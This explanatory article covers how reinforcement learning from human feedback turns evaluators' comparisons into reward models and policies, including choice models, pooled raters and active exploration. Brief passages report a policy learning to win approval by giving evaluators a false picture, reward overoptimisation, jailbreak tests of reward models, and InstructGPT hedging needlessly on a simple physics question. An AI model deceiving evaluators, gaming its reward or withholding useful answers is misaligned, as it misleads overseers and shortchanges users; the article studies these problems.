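# How an AI learns what people want during reinforcement learning from human feedback

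## How human judgments become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour. Engineers use it for tasks where nobody can write the goal as a formula but people can recognise good work. Researchers first applied the modern form of the method to video games and simulated robots, and it became widely known through ChatGPT, OpenAI's 2022 chatbot. Usually, a person called the evaluator compares two pieces of behaviour and picks the better one. The training procedure has to infer what people want from many such choices, and then produce a system that does it.

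In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to receive more. This works well for Go, where the rules settle who has won, but badly for a task like scrambling an egg. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used the egg example in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* to explain why they wanted an alternative. A simple reward formula that roughly captures the task, they noted, often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what people want. Demonstrations can sometimes replace the formula, but a person can't easily demonstrate how to move a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human one. Comparing two attempts is much easier. The idea that choices reveal goals is older than machine learning, and Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) trace it to the economic theory of revealed preference in *Open Problems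 and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

### Policy, trajectory, reward and return

A thermostat can illustrate the basic terms. The example comes from Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook also known as the RLHF Book. The state is the current room temperature, and the available actions are turning the heater on and turning it off. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states the system passes through, here the temperatures over an evening. The reward is the value of a single state: 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target, and 0 otherwise. The return is the sum of the rewards over the whole trajectory:

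G(s₀, …, s_T) = R(s₀) + R(s₁) + … + R(s_T)

Here s₀ to s_T are the successive states, R is the reward of each, and G is the return. (Many texts reduce later rewards by a discount factor, which doesn't affect the argument here.) Turning on the heater in a freezing room brings no immediate reward, but it is the right action because it leads to many rewarded states later. Training therefore aims for a high return. At first the thermostat switches the heater at random, and over many trials it settles on a sensible rule.

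For a chatbot, the policy is the language model, which assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. An episode is usually one prompt and one response, and the response receives a single score, so the reward and the return are the same. They differ when a system takes many steps before anyone judges it.

In RLHF, the function R has to be estimated from evaluators' choices because the system isn't given it. The estimate is the reward model, normally a neural network, which is trained to predict how favourably people will judge a piece of behaviour.

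### From comparisons to a trained policy

Christiano and colleagues ran three processes at once. A policy acted in a simulated world and trained on scores from a reward model, an evaluator compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long, and the reward model adjusted its scores to fit the comparisons so far. Contractors typically took three to five seconds per comparison. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright, though no one had written a reward for that behaviour. People judged less than 1% of what the agent did in these experiments, because the reward model could score the rest.

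People had to keep comparing clips throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start, the policy moved on to situations that the early clips did not cover, and the reward model had captured only part of the goal. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to score, and rallied endlessly.

The version for language models starts from a pretrained model, a network that has learned to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Such a model already knows a great deal, but it continues text where a user would want an answer. Given a question about the capital of France, it may go on to ask about the capital of Germany. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into a model they called InstructGPT in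 three steps, which became the standard recipe:

1. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the model learned to imitate them, using some 13,000 prompts.
2. For some 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's responses from best to worst. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs. A reward model, built from a language model whose last layer had been replaced by one that outputs a single number, learned to give the preferred response in each pair the higher score.
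3. On 31,000 prompts, this time with no human labels, the model wrote responses, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring responses more likely.

The last step includes a brake. For a prompt x and a response y, training maximises the average of

r(x, y) − λ log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where r is the reward model's score, π(y | x) is the probability that the current policy gives the response, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that the policy gave it before reinforcement learning began. If the new policy makes a response far more likely than the old one did, the logarithm is large and the policy pays for it. The number λ sets the price. Averaged over responses, this penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The reason for the brake is that the reward model is only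 an estimate, and it is least trustworthy on responses unlike those it was fitted to. Lambert describes the usual result of pushing too hard: the training score keeps rising while performance on the real task eventually falls.

The recipe met its goal of producing responses that people prefer. Contractors preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

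Developers have since varied every part of this process. Some collect graded ratings and reduce them to a choice between two responses. Many have another AI model judge some or all of the comparisons. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, trains the policy on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. RLHF is now one of several training stages, alongside imitation of good examples and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Despite these changes, the chosen response in a comparison is still only the better of the two, and both may be wrong.

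### The choice model

To get from choices to scores, the training procedure needs an assumption about how people choose. Nearly all of RLHF uses this one:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(G(A) − G(B)))

The left side is the probability that the evaluator picks A over B, where A and B are two trajectories or two responses. G(A) and G(B) are their returns, measured by what the evaluator actually values. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a probability. It maps zero to one half, large positive numbers to nearly 1, and large negative numbers to nearly 0. The positive number β describes how reliably the evaluator picks the better option. When β is near zero, the evaluator picks almost at random, and when β is very large, the evaluator almost always picks the better option.

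Suppose β is 1. If A and B are equally good, the evaluator picks A half the time. If A is one point better, the evaluator picks it about 73% of the time, and if A is three points better, about 95%. Doubling β raises the 73% to 88%.

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. Chess ratings work similarly, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other. AI researchers call an evaluator who chooses this way Boltzmann-rational, because the same exponential form appears in physics, where β is an inverse temperature.

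Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the observed choices probable. For each pair, the procedure computes a loss,

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

and adjusts the reward model to lower it. If the model already scores the preferred response three points higher, the loss is about 0.05 and little changes. If it scores that response three points lower, the loss is about 3.05 and the correction is large. There is no β in this loss because the reward model can absorb it by stretching or shrinking its scores.

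Real people do not choose exactly as the formula predicts. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, call the assumption false in practice but optimistic, because they expect real evaluators to cause problems at least as bad as those caused by their idealised evaluator. Under the formula, people almost never make mistakes when one option is much better. Real people sometimes press the wrong button however obvious the answer, so Christiano and colleagues had already added an assumed 10% chance of a random response.

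A more fundamental objection, made by Knox and colleagues and taken up in *SP3O* (2026), is that people judge a clip partly by where it ends. If two clips of a walking robot contain equal reward, but one ends with the robot upright and the other with it starting to topple, most people would prefer the first. A formula that adds up only the reward within each clip can't account for this preference. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, also ask why a model designed for matches among players should suit language models at all, given that evaluators compare only a small number of prompts and responses with one another.

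The single "human" whose G the formula describes is a kind of average, and its preferences may not match those of any actual person. Ouyang and colleagues fitted one reward model to the choices of a whole team of contractors, and any two of them agreed only about 73% of the time. The reward models they tested had nearly as high a success rate, predicting the choices of contractors in their training data about 72% of the time and those of other contractors about 70%.

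### Three places where learning happens

Something like learning what people want can happen in at least three places in RLHF, so saying that "the AI" learns it is imprecise.

The reward model learns from examples with known answers, which are the evaluators' choices. After training, its scores stay fixed until someone collects more comparisons and retrains it.

The policy learns by trying responses, receiving scores, and shifting towards whatever scored well. It doesn't need to represent the evaluator as a person with beliefs and wishes. Scott Emmons, a co-author of *When Your AIs Deceive You*, stressed in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (Filan, 2024) that the paper's definition of deception deliberately assumes nothing about the agent's internal reasoning. A policy can learn through trial and error alone to earn a thumbs up, including by giving the evaluator a false picture of what happened.

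Finally, the trained agent may learn about the person it serves while doing the task. A travel assistant might ask whether the user minds a stopover, or infer the answer from an earlier complaint about airports. Standard RLHF doesn't require such behaviour, but will reinforce it if evaluators reward it. Researchers have also formalized the idea as assistance games, in which a human and an AI share a goal that only the human knows at the start. Christiano and colleagues noted that their method fits a version of this framework in which the human can only state preferences.

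A reward model can predict the recorded choices well and still overrate some strange response that the policy later produces. An agent can also have a very accurate model of what its user wants while its training pushes it towards something else.

### What the system knows at the start

In the robot and game experiments, the policy began with random behaviour and no information about the goal. Many simulated tasks end when the robot falls over, which hints that falling is bad. Christiano and colleagues removed this hint by changing the tasks so that a fall no longer ended them. Human feedback was then the policy's only guide to what it should do.

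Pretraining gives a language model a lot of information about what people want, because human writing is full of their wishes, fears and complaints. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024), a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, gives the example of a robot that enters a room to clean it and finds a carefully built house of cards. Around 2015, she worried that the robot would have no way to tell that the house of cards should stay. By 2024, Google's Gemini model answered correctly when she asked. She now worries that developers have no reliable way to extract this information and make it the target of training, so they fit a reward model to feedback instead. She thought asking the model what people would want was promising, but its answers could flip when she reworded the question. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023)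 also thought later systems might predict human judgments well enough to make new labels unnecessary.

A model may know what most people like in a summary without knowing whether a particular reader wants three lines or three pages, or what the summary is for. The evaluator may not know either. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to infer the intention behind each prompt, but the contractors had not written most of the prompts and could not see where the responses would be used. The contractors also followed instructions written by the researchers. Their feedback therefore reflected the researchers' views and their own guesses, as well as what the user wanted.

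When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there were too many factors to predict the outcome accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their own instructions had partly caused this. They had told contractors to reward humility about uncertain matters, so the contractors may have favoured responses that hedged, and the reward model may have learned to do the same. If so, the training reproduced the evaluators' preferences quite accurately, but the user got a worse answer. The same training also roughly halved how often the model made up facts in tasks where it should have relied only on the text supplied, which users presumably did want.

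Casper and colleagues attribute the general problem to the data. The reward model learns from human approval, and there is no independent record of what was desirable to check it against. When approval and the person's real goal favour the same response, a system that has learned either one will behave the same way. Its behaviour can show which it has learned only when the two favour different responses, as they can when the evaluator misunderstands the task or sees only part of the work.

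## What comparisons reveal about a person's goals

Learning from comparisons works best when the evaluator sees everything the AI does and chooses exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. The evaluator's choices then reveal almost everything a training procedure needs, and much of that information comes from the evaluator's mistakes.

### Strength of preference

An evaluator who never made mistakes would reveal only an order. If they always picked A over B and B over C, nobody could tell whether A was slightly better than B or enormously better. Because mistakes become rarer as the gap in return grows, the error rate measures the gap. Solving the formula for it gives

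G(A) − G(B) = (1/β) ln( p / (1 − p) )

where p is the share of the time that the evaluator picks A. If p is 80%, the odds are 4 to 1 and the gap is ln 4/β, or about 1.39/β. If p is 95%, the odds are 19 to 1 and the gap is ln 19/β, or about 2.94/β.

The size of the gaps matters when an action has an uncertain outcome. Suppose the evaluator picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 95% of the time, and the agent must choose between getting B for certain and a gamble that ends in either A or C. The agent can't decide from the ranking alone, but given the gaps implied by these percentages, the gamble is worth taking only if it ends in A more than about 68% of the time. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) showed in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that noisy comparisons like these are generally more informative about a person's goals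 than error-free ones.

If β is unknown, the choices determine only the relative sizes of the gaps between returns. A careful evaluator with weak preferences can make the same choices as a careless one with strong preferences. This is mostly harmless for a single evaluator, because multiplying every return by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best.

Measuring a gap takes many comparisons, though. If the evaluator picks A in 80 out of 100 comparisons with B, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.9/β to 2/β. Large gaps are harder to measure because evaluators rarely make the mistakes that would reveal their size. More data solves this problem, but in practice evaluators rarely judge the same pair many times, so the reward model has to rely on evidence from similar pairs.

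### What all the comparisons together determine

With unlimited data, a procedure could estimate the evaluator's choice probability for every pair of complete trajectories. Skalse and colleagues showed that these probabilities determine the return of every trajectory up to a single additive constant. The probabilities for choices between one reference trajectory and each of the others give the differences in return, so only the reference's own return remains unknown. Changing that number shifts the expected return of every policy by the same amount, so it can't change which policy is best.

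Comparisons of complete trajectories don't determine the reward of each state. Suppose a robot's task is to deliver a cup of tea. One reward function gives 10 points for delivery. Another gives 4 points for picking up the cup and 6 for delivering it, and takes back the 4 points if the robot puts the cup down or finishes without delivering it. Every complete trajectory earns the same total under both functions, so an evaluator would make the same choices under either, and the same policy is best. Researchers call this kind of change potential shaping. Comparisons of short clips can remove the ambiguity, and Skalse and colleagues proved that they determine the reward of every possible step if the clips can be as short as a single step, or even empty.

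For a language model, the scores include a separate unknown constant for each prompt, because evaluators usually compare responses to the same prompt. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that scores are comparable only between items connected by similar comparisons. This does no harm in training, where the policy only chooses among responses to the prompt it was given. It would matter if a developer used the scores to judge whether the model is better at poems or code.

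As in the Pong experiment, the learned reward may also fail in situations that the comparisons did not cover. If a developer moves the agent to a new environment, more comparisons would help only if they came from that environment.

### When mistakes do not track the gap

These results depend on the exact form of the evaluator's noise. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, examined what happens when β varies from one comparison to the next, because some differences are easier to notice than others. Two summaries of a contract may split evaluators evenly because they are equally good. They may also split them evenly because one misstates a deadline and few people check. Xing calls the first comparison "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden". The Bradley–Terry model treats both as a small gap. (Here the evaluator could have found the error; behaviour that the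 evaluator has no way of seeing creates a further ambiguity, which a later section covers.)

In Xing's main example, three responses have true values of 2, 1 and 0. The evaluator notices the difference between B and C easily and the other differences with difficulty:

| Comparison | True gap | Evaluator picks the better one |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 60% |
| B against C | 1 | 88% |
| A against C | 2 | 60% |

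The majority is right in every comparison, yet the fitted reward model ranks B above A. If the formula held, the first two rows would imply that A beats C about 92% of the time. No set of scores can fit all three rows, so the fitted scores are a compromise, and B ranks first because it beats C by such a wide margin.

Further comparisons would only measure the 60%, 88% and 60% more precisely. Xing proved that choice probabilities alone are not enough to separate a person's goals from their attention and habits, such as a tendency to pick the first option. Even when the evaluator's attentiveness is known, halving it roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed to find out which response is better.

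The first two rows contradict the third, and real data can be checked for the same kind of inconsistency. Xing analysed 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two chatbots. No set of scores could represent about 4.2% of the variation in the votes, compared with 2.5% expected from chance alone. This is good evidence that the formula is wrong for these votes, though the misfit is small. Inattention may not be the cause, because the votes came from many people and prompts, and pooling them can produce the same pattern.

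### Goals and irrationality

An AI can't learn both an evaluator's goals and their error pattern from behaviour alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a goal plus a "planner", which turns the goal into behaviour, biases included. For any goal, some planner would produce exactly the behaviour observed, so even perfect knowledge of what the person does in every situation rules out no goal.

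The evaluator who picks A 80% of the time may do so because A is better by 1.39/β and the evaluator is usually right, or because B is better by the same amount and the evaluator is usually wrong. The Bradley–Terry model excludes the second explanation by requiring β to be positive, which is a sensible assumption about people but doesn't come from the data.

Simplicity, which scientists often use to choose among theories that fit equally well, gives little reason to reject the perverse explanation of a person's behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. The program for a person who pursues a goal competently is nearly as long as the program for one who pursues the opposite goal and reliably chooses the worst actions for achieving it, since the second needs only two extra minus signs. Some useless explanations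 are simpler than any sensible one, such as that the person has no goals and just behaves this way, or that they want to do exactly what they do and succeed perfectly. A sensible explanation has to describe human biases in detail, including why irrelevant numbers shift what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjectured that sensible explanations are always more complex, and gave informal arguments for this. They did prove that some assumption about people has to come from outside the data, though it may not need to be a strong one. People often agree when they judge one another's goals and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that work fairly well. Armstrong and Mindermann called these normative assumptions, and hoped that a small set of them would let an AI infer the rest. A developer can also measure how often evaluators err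 on tasks with known answers, but applying that error rate to other tasks requires assuming that people make similar mistakes there.

### Evaluators who are still finding out what they want

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many judgments have no settled preference behind them. This challenges the assumption so far that evaluators have settled goals, even if they act on them badly. Ghafouri and colleagues cite decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or changed their answers when the wording changed. In two datasets of human feedback, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, but worry that on contested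 questions of value, more answers may only give a more precise average of guesses.

A person may also have a real goal and discover it by trial. Someone new to films may watch several genres before realising that they like thrillers most. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI that watches such a person. The person repeatedly chooses among options and experiences the reward of each choice. The AI sees only the choices and has to infer the rewards, and what it can infer depends on how the person learns.

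In one version, the AI knows only that the person's average shortfall, compared with always picking the best option, shrinks towards zero over time. The AI can then learn which option is best by guessing that it is the person's most recent choice. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the total shortfall from following these guesses is at most one point more than the person's own.

An AI that sees only which option a person chooses can't reliably learn how much they like the others. Suppose the person watches a thriller every night. They may love thrillers and hate every other genre, or they may like all genres equally. Either would explain their choices, so the AI could watch for years without finding out which is true. It could recommend another thriller, but it wouldn't know what to suggest if none was available.

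In the other version, the person picks options with Boltzmann probabilities based on their current estimates of the rewards, and those estimates converge to the truth. They still sometimes pick worse options, so the AI can estimate the rewards by counting how often they pick each option and taking logarithms, much as in the formula for p above. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if the person learns quickly enough, the AI's average error about the whole set of rewards shrinks towards zero. Early choices based on less accurate estimates cause no lasting error because later choices outnumber them.

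More data therefore helps with a person who is learning, but only if they keep making informative mistakes. The guarantee starts once the person has tried every option at least once, and it is weak when they pick some options very rarely. It also assumes that the AI knows β. Abdel Sadek and colleagues only conjecture that similar guarantees hold for how well the AI predicts the person's eventual choice probabilities. They also point out that real people don't fit the model, since exact Boltzmann choices would require a perfect estimate of each option's value.

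### Pooled raters

As with InstructGPT, developers usually fit one set of scores to many people's choices. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Suppose the information is worth −1 point to 80% of users, who find it a slight nuisance, and 20 points to the other 20%. On average it is worth 3.2 points. But with β equal to 1, well-off users choose the answer that includes it about 27% of the time and the others nearly always do, so it wins only 42% of comparisons. The reward model therefore learns to score that answer lower, because each choice counts equally, however much the person cares about it.

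Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the fitted scores rank options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. This explains Xing's example, where B wins 64% of its comparisons on average and A wins 60%. Pooling is harmless when people's disagreements are independent and follow the same pattern for every option. Otherwise the Borda ranking can differ from the ranking by average value, which even unlimited anonymous comparisons can't always recover.

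The Borda count also depends on which alternatives the evaluators saw. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two groups of users and three responses. When the third response rises from 2% to 4% of the sample, the Borda count reverses the order of the other two, although nobody's preferences have changed.

Pooling raters' choices can also affect safety. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness choices scored the harmful answer higher 3.7% of the time, and one trained on all the data did so 25.1% of the time. They then trained a model to predict a range of scores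 for each response, with a wide range where raters' criteria conflict. Judging responses by the low end of the range cut the rate to 13.4%, with only a small loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness.

Researchers disagree about how bad pooling can get. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) studied the ratio of the best possible average value for users to the average they get from a trained policy. In the worst case for RLHF, this ratio grows exponentially with β. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traced this growth to a mismatch between the responses people compared and those the starting policy tends to produce. Without the mismatch, RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best guarantee any method can offer. Since evaluators often rank the model's own responses, the exponential case is probably not typical, but some loss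 remains.

Collecting comparisons differently can reveal things about raters' preferences that more comparisons of the same kind don't. If raters split evenly between a long summary and a short one, they may all be indifferent or they may form two opposed camps. Asking the same people again would show which, because members of a camp would repeat their answers. In *WorldJen* (2026), a study of AI-generated video, one rater judged 750 pairs twice and gave the same answer 89.7% of the time, while different raters agreed with one another only 66.9% of the time. This suggests that much of the disagreement reflected lasting differences in taste, though the evidence is thin because only one person was retested. Shirali and colleagues found that even two labels from each rater allow a partial correction for such differences. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) shows that asking people to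 pick the best of three options can reveal which preferences go together, something pairwise choices can't do.

Even a complete record of people's choices can't show whether one rater cares more than another or is just more careful, because each person's choices fix the gaps between their scores only up to a factor of that person's own β. To average their goals, a developer has to decide how much each person's points should count.

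## Choosing which behaviour to show the evaluator

Evaluators can judge only the behaviour they see. If a chatbot always answers medical questions with a long list of caveats, people can show which list they like better, but not that they would rather have a short, direct answer. The chatbot has to try a short answer first. Researchers call this exploration: trying options whose value is uncertain in order to learn from the result. Human judgments are expensive, so the training procedure has to decide which of the many possible trials are worth a person's time. (A chatbot can also put a question to its user directly, which a later section covers.)

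### Leaving the choice to chance

The simplest method is to draw two responses at random from the current policy and ask the evaluator which is better. A language model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so the two responses usually differ in some way. This is called passive exploration, and it works well when good responses turn up often. But if the model gives the best response to some prompt only once in 10,000 attempts, the evaluator will see it in only about one in 5,000 comparisons. Training also makes responses that are already common more likely, which can make the rare response rarer still.

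Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) proved in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that passive exploration can be very slow. In their example, the model has only two possible responses and rarely gives the better one at the start. The number of comparisons needed depends on λ, which sets how strongly training penalises the policy for departing from its starting behaviour. With λ at 0.01, there is a real chance that the policy is still well short of the best one after 134,000 comparisons. With λ at 0.005, the same is true after 36 billion. This chance doesn't vanish as λ falls. A low λ lets the policy change a lot, so passive exploration can fail badly when developers want training to produce something new.

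### Asking where reward models disagree

In their 2017 experiments with robots and games, Christiano and colleagues tried to choose more useful comparisons. They fitted an ensemble of three reward models, each to a different random sample of the choices collected so far. For every pair of clips they planned to show, they drew ten candidate pairs, had each model predict the evaluator's choice, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. They called this method a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random. They would have preferred to choose pairs by the expected value of the information each would provide.

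Disagreement does capture something that plain uncertainty misses. Suppose an ensemble of four reward models considers three pairs of responses:

| Pair | Each model's predicted chance that the evaluator picks the first | Average | Variance | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally good summaries | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 bits |
| A formal reply and a casual one | 90%, 90%, 10%, 10% | 50% | 0.16 | 0.53 bits |
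| A clear answer and a garbled one | 95%, 95%, 95%, 95% | 95% | 0 | 0 bits |

The average prediction is 50% for both the summaries and the replies, so a procedure that looked only at averages would treat them alike. But two of the models gave the formal reply nine times the probability that the other two did. If all four models were equally credible beforehand and the evaluator picks the formal reply, the probability that the first two are right rises from 50% to 90%. If the evaluator picks one of the summaries, the models' credibility doesn't change, because all four gave that choice the same probability. The last column measures how much information one answer would provide, on average, about which models are right.

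The models can agree and still be wrong, because they learn from the same comparisons and usually share most of their structure.

Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, built a training method on this distinction. To find pairs that are close to a coin flip, they average the entropy of the models' predictions,

(1/K) Σ H(pₖ), with H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

where K is the number of models and pₖ is the probability that model k gives to the first response. The result is 0.69 for the two summaries, the highest possible value, and 0.33 for the two replies. AERO drops any pair above 0.6, which roughly means that the typical model puts the chance between 29% and 71%.

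AERO also selects which prompts need an evaluator. The policy writes 20 responses to each prompt, and each reward model in the ensemble votes for the response it scores highest. If the votes are widely split, a pair of responses goes to the evaluator. If most of the votes agree, the ensemble labels a pair itself. These labels train only the policy, because the reward models would otherwise be learning from their own predictions.

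On the largest model Singhal and colleagues tested, which had eight billion parameters, AERO used 18,300 evaluator labels. An earlier ensemble method, SEA, needed 27,300 to reach almost the same score on a standard test of instruction following, and passive exploration scored lower even with 38,400. This was a single run, but smaller models gave broadly similar results over several runs. In one check on a smaller model, the researchers sent the evaluator the same share of prompts but chose them at random, and the policy did worse. This suggests that the benefit came from AERO's choice of prompts, not merely from sending fewer. Dropping the coin-flip pairs helped only slightly.

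The evaluator in these experiments was a reward model that always gave the same answer to the same pair. With real people, AERO's filter would also drop pairs on which raters split into two opposed camps, including pairs about some of the questions people care about most.

### Choosing the most informative pair

Disagreement can also guide which responses to show for a given prompt. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) compared passive exploration with several alternatives and found that double Thompson sampling worked best. Roughly, this method picks a reward model at random from the ensemble and takes the response that model scores highest, then repeats the draw to get a second response. A response therefore appears about as often as models in the ensemble score it highest. The method greatly reduced the number of comparisons needed, but the comparisons were used to train only the reward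 model, not the language model.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained both together at Google DeepMind. They started from a version of Google's Gemma model with nine billion parameters, which had learned to imitate good responses but had not been through RLHF. Their method, information-directed exploration, repeats four steps:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to a prompt, which makes 120 possible pairs.
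2. Each of 100 ensemble members predicts the probability that the evaluator would choose one response over the other, for every pair.
3. The procedure sends the evaluator the pair with the greatest variance among these predictions.
4. After 64 prompts, the procedure updates the reward model, the ensemble and the policy, and moves on to new prompts.

The rule for picking a pair is nearly the same as in 2017. The main differences are that the ensemble is larger, with a hundred members, and the policy is constantly updated. A hundred full reward models would take far too much computation, so the members share one large network and differ only in small networks attached to its end, which add less than 5% to the number of parameters. Each member includes a random part that training never changes, so the members' predictions differ until the data make them agree.

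One prompt was a request to classify a comment about getting water from food as positive or negative. The pair with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and an evaluator's choice between these would reveal almost nothing. The pair with the most variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", which classify the comment differently. These rankings change during training. Once the ensemble's predictions agree that people prefer one kind of answer, the variance of such pairs falls and the procedure selects other pairs.

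Asghari and colleagues compared four ways of training. Offline RLHF collects every comparison from the starting policy, fits the reward model, and then trains the policy. Periodic RLHF retrains both from the beginning after every 400 batches of 64 comparisons. Online RLHF updates both after every batch, but sends the evaluator two of the 16 responses at random. Information-directed exploration also updates both after every batch, but chooses the pair by variance. The researchers scored each policy by how often the evaluator preferred its responses to the starting model's on 1,000 prompts not used in training.

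With fewer than 20,000 labels, information-directed exploration matched the performance of offline RLHF with 200,000. Only part of this tenfold gain comes from choosing better pairs, because the two methods also differ in how often they update the policy. Online RLHF with random pairs did much better than offline RLHF, and choosing pairs by variance brought another large improvement.

The online methods also needed a small correction. Training makes a response more likely when the reward model gives it more than a 50% chance of beating its rival, and less likely otherwise. With this signal alone, performance rose for a while and then collapsed. The researchers prevented this by adding a small positive number to every signal, which they call an affirmative nudge.

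The feedback in this experiment came from a reward model, not from people. Google had trained the reward model on real human choices, and it was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model than Gemma. It scored both responses and then chose one at random, with the probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula. This is a reasonable stand-in for complicated preferences, but its errors follow the formula exactly, unlike those of real evaluators.

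The experiment showed the tenfold gain, but the widely quoted thousandfold gain is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each method's results and extended both. If the curves keep their shape, information-directed exploration with a million labels would match offline RLHF with a billion. The experiment had only 200,000 training prompts, so the offline curve extends 5,000 times beyond the data.

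*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reports that active selection offered little or no improvement over random sampling when modern language models trained by an online version of direct preference optimisation. It attributes this to how much these models have already learned about good answers, and to their own random responses providing a rich enough set of comparisons. The study covered models of up to seven billion parameters, two datasets and a single selection strategy, which picked prompts by entropy and then filtered pairs by the gap in their predicted rewards. The strategy did not look for disagreement within an ensemble. This may explain why the results differ from AERO's, since high entropy can simply mean that a prompt has many equally good answers.

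### Giving uncertain responses a bonus

A pair can be highly informative without helping to improve the policy, as when an ensemble disagrees about which of two terrible answers is worse. Optimism, an older principle from reinforcement learning, concentrates on options that might turn out to be good. The agent acts on the most favourable view of the world that is consistent with its data, so it either earns a high reward or finds out that the view was wrong and corrects its estimate.

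To apply this to a language model, Xie and colleagues used a fact about the penalised objective from the first section. For any set of scores r, the policy that does best under the penalty satisfies

λ log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) = r(x, y) − V(x)

where π₀ is the starting policy and V(x) is the highest penalised value that any policy could achieve on prompt x. The left side therefore works as an implied score for response y, measured against the best that the policy could expect on that prompt. Direct preference optimisation relies on the same fact.

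Their method, XPO, chooses the policy that minimises

α Σ log π(ỹ | x) − Σ log σ( λ log( π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x) ) − λ log( π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x) ) )

Both sums run over the comparisons collected so far. In each comparison, y₊ is the response the evaluator preferred and y₋ the one they rejected. The second sum is the usual loss for fitting choices, applied to the implied scores. The first sum is new, with ỹ a response drawn from the starting policy and α the strength of the bonus. Making these ordinary responses less likely lowers the sum, so training shifts probability towards responses that the starting policy seldom gives. In the equation for implied scores, lowering the left side while r stays the same raises V. The method in effect assumes that something better than the ordinary responses exists, and evaluators' choices move the policy back if it doesn't.

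With this term, the number of comparisons needed no longer grows exponentially as λ falls. It still grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, as it does in all earlier guarantees based on the Bradley–Terry model. In a small experiment by Xie and colleagues, XPO performed as well as methods without a deliberate bonus while using much less preference data.

Many other bonuses rest on a different formula. They fit the reward model by minimising

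loss(r) − κ max J(π, r)

where J is the penalised objective, the maximum is over all policies π, and κ sets the size of the bonus. The idea is to prefer scores under which some policy could do very well. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, proved that under the usual KL penalty this bonus achieves nothing: training produces the same set of policies with it as without it. The reason lies in the unknown constant that comparisons leave in the scores for each prompt. Adding 10 points to every response raises the bonus by 10, but it changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. The reward model can collect the bonus without becoming optimistic about anything in particular.

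With some other penalties, the result is worse, because the bonus favours responses that the starting model already gives often. Several published methods avoid this problem in practice because their code uses approximations that differ from the formula. XPO is one of them, and Li and colleagues showed that the bonus its code computes is optimistic under their definition.

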